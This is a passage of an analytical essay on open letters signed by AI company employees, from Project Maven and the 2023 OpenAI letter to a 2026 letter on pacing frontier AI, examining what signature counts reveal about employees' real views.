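| Main risk to signers | Displeasing managers | Losing their jobs and shares if the threat failed | Retaliation and legal action | Small, since executives signed too |
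| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Altman returned | Hard to separate from other events | Executives endorsed a slower pace, but President Trump rejected a slowdown |

In 2018, about 4% of Google's staff signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw from Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and to promise that the company would never build technology for war. Some employees resigned, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. The letter apparently helped to change the decision, perhaps because AI engineers were scarce and the contract was small by Google's standards. Employees who didn't sign may have supported the project, agreed with the letter but been afraid to sign, or never read it.

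The thirteen signers of the Right to Warn letter had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support "a culture of open criticism". South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* adds that they wanted protection from retaliation.

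The six anonymous signers gave readers a reason to take that demand seriously, because they evidently expected some harm from giving their names. But a letter with thirteen signers can't show how many colleagues shared the fear. The letter's effect is also unclear, because OpenAI had already dropped its harshest exit terms and others were asking for the protections that California later passed.

### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

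OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday, staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow him to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Gulf News cited reports of as many as 500 signers, and *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* (Vance, Ludlow and Savov) reported about 600. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) put the number above 700 that evening. *95 Percent of OpenAI Employees Threaten to Follow Sam Altman* (AIPressRoom) reported that it reached 738 of around 770 employees.

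The quick rise in signatures looks like one of Granovetter's cascades, but the count could have risen just as quickly if nearly everyone already supported the letter and some signed later only because they had been asleep. To distinguish the two, we would need to know whether late signers had first refused and then changed their minds when they saw the names.

When the letter reached 738 signatures, only about 32 employees had not signed, and colleagues could identify them by comparing the list with a staff directory. They would stand out if Altman returned. By then, signing was probably safer than refusing, even though the letter opposed the board that formally controlled the company.

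According to Wccftech, several current and former employees later told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, and some said they had felt pressure to sign. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) repeats this and adds that staff saw Microsoft as bureaucratic. Neither article adds independent evidence, and Business Insider's interviews cannot show how many people felt pressured. Denials would not settle the question either, because employees eager to sign would hardly have noticed any pressure.

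Many also had a financial reason to sign. Employees had been about to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman. Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report puts the typical equity package at $2 million over four years. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match the staff's pay, though some doubted it would. An employee could therefore have signed out of loyalty to Altman, belief in the mission, fear of standing out, or a wish to sell shares, and may not have known which mattered most.

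The signers accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company". The board was supposed to protect that same mission from commercial pressure. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of journalist Keach Hagey's account, its members had come to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should be replaced. Staff had to choose a side before they knew the board's full reasons, so their signatures are weak evidence of whether those reasons were good.

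The chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to dismiss Altman on Friday and signed the letter by Monday. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that he had apologized publicly and that staff had pressed him over the weekend to change his position. He may have come to believe that the dismissal would destroy the company, or he may have given in to the pressure, so even a board member's signature is weak evidence of his private opinion.

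The Irish Times also reported that the board was prepared to test whether staff would really quit. The letter worked as a threat, but Altman returned within days, so the board never learned whether the signers would have carried it out. The letter may also have led anyone at OpenAI who shared the board's doubts to keep them private.

### A letter that the companies welcomed

Pacing the Frontier, published on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). A day later, Nolan (2026) described it as a request to prepare for a slowdown in case one became necessary (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

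In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signers on the first day. It had 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The list began with executives, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A hesitant researcher could see before signing that her own company's leaders were unlikely to object.

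OpenAI supported the letter too. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes a company statement that the world would need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. Employees may still have meant every word, but a letter their employer helped write is poor evidence that they can oppose that employer.

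The demand was also easy for companies to accept. The signers made the race argument, citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company could slow down alone. They addressed the government rather than their own managers, and no company had to cancel a launch. When employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release particular models, they spoke to Axios only anonymously.

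The letter could still make later objections easier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it helped establish common knowledge of a possible need for coordination. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher may have guessed that her colleagues were worried, but she can rely on their support more confidently once they have all signed the letter.

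In early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter about military use of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signers believed that the US government was pressing AI companies to loosen their limits on such use by making each company fear that the others would give in. They wrote that this would work only "if none of us know where the others stand". The letter could make employees at one company more willing to speak up by showing them that employees at another shared their concerns.

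People who sign the same letter can also disagree widely. The July list includes both Amodei and Jacob Coxon, who resigned six weeks later and was willing to go further than Amodei in slowing AI down. Seventy signers added public comments, which are more informative than the number of signatures. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misaligned models at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a slowdown or an indefinite ban, which goes much further than the letter.

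By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. The signatories included all three researchers OpenAI dismissed that month, but also Saachi Jain, the head of safety, so signing did little to identify someone as a dissenter.

### What a count can reveal about belief

The number of signatures on an employee letter means little without some idea of what employees risked by signing or by refusing. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 employees privately support a letter. The table uses invented rates to show how many signatures it might get in three situations.

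| Situation | Supporters who sign | Others who sign | Signatures | Share of signers who support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders oppose it, names public | 20% | 0% | 8 | 100% |
| Names secret | 75% | 5% | 33 | 91% |
| Leaders welcome it, names public | 90% | 50% | 66 | 55% |

The same employee opinions can produce 8, 33 or 66 signatures. When leaders oppose a letter, the count is best read as the minimum number of employees who agree with it. Signers probably mean what they say, because they have accepted a risk, but people who did not sign may well agree too. The Project Maven and Right to Warn letters fit this description fairly well.

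When leaders welcome a letter, the number of signatures may exaggerate support for it, since signing is easy and can please the boss. At companies that recruit people who worry about AI, most of those who signed in July may still have agreed with every word, but no one can tell from the signatures alone who agreed and who signed to please leadership.

Employees may also not know which leaders' views will matter. In November 2023 OpenAI's board opposed the letter, but Gulf News lists Mira Murati, a top executive, among the signers. The board had appointed her to replace Altman and then demoted her. Employees had to guess who would be in charge the following week. As more people signed, Altman's return became more likely, so refusing became riskier and a signature became weaker evidence that the signer agreed with the letter.

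Anonymity reduces both the pressure to sign and the pressure not to. It protects supporters from hostile managers and lets reluctant colleagues claim to have signed. With 267 anonymous signers on the July list, nobody could be sure that a particular colleague had refused. The last 32 people at OpenAI who had not signed in 2023 lacked that protection. The disadvantage is that readers must trust the organizers to check that anonymous signers work where they claim to.

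Signing anonymously is some evidence of fear. On the July list, roughly 35% of signers from Google withheld their names, compared with 24% at Anthropic and about one in six at OpenAI and Meta. Google's staff may have felt less protected, or may be more used to staying out of the press. Some people also hide their names to avoid harassment by strangers, which has nothing to do with their managers.

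An organizer could find out what staff believe by asking all of them in a secret poll, before publishing any names, whether they support the letter. If 40% supported it in the poll but only 8% signed, that would suggest some supporters were afraid to sign, though others might simply dislike petitions. If 40% supported it and 66% signed, at least 26% of the staff would have signed a letter they did not privately support.
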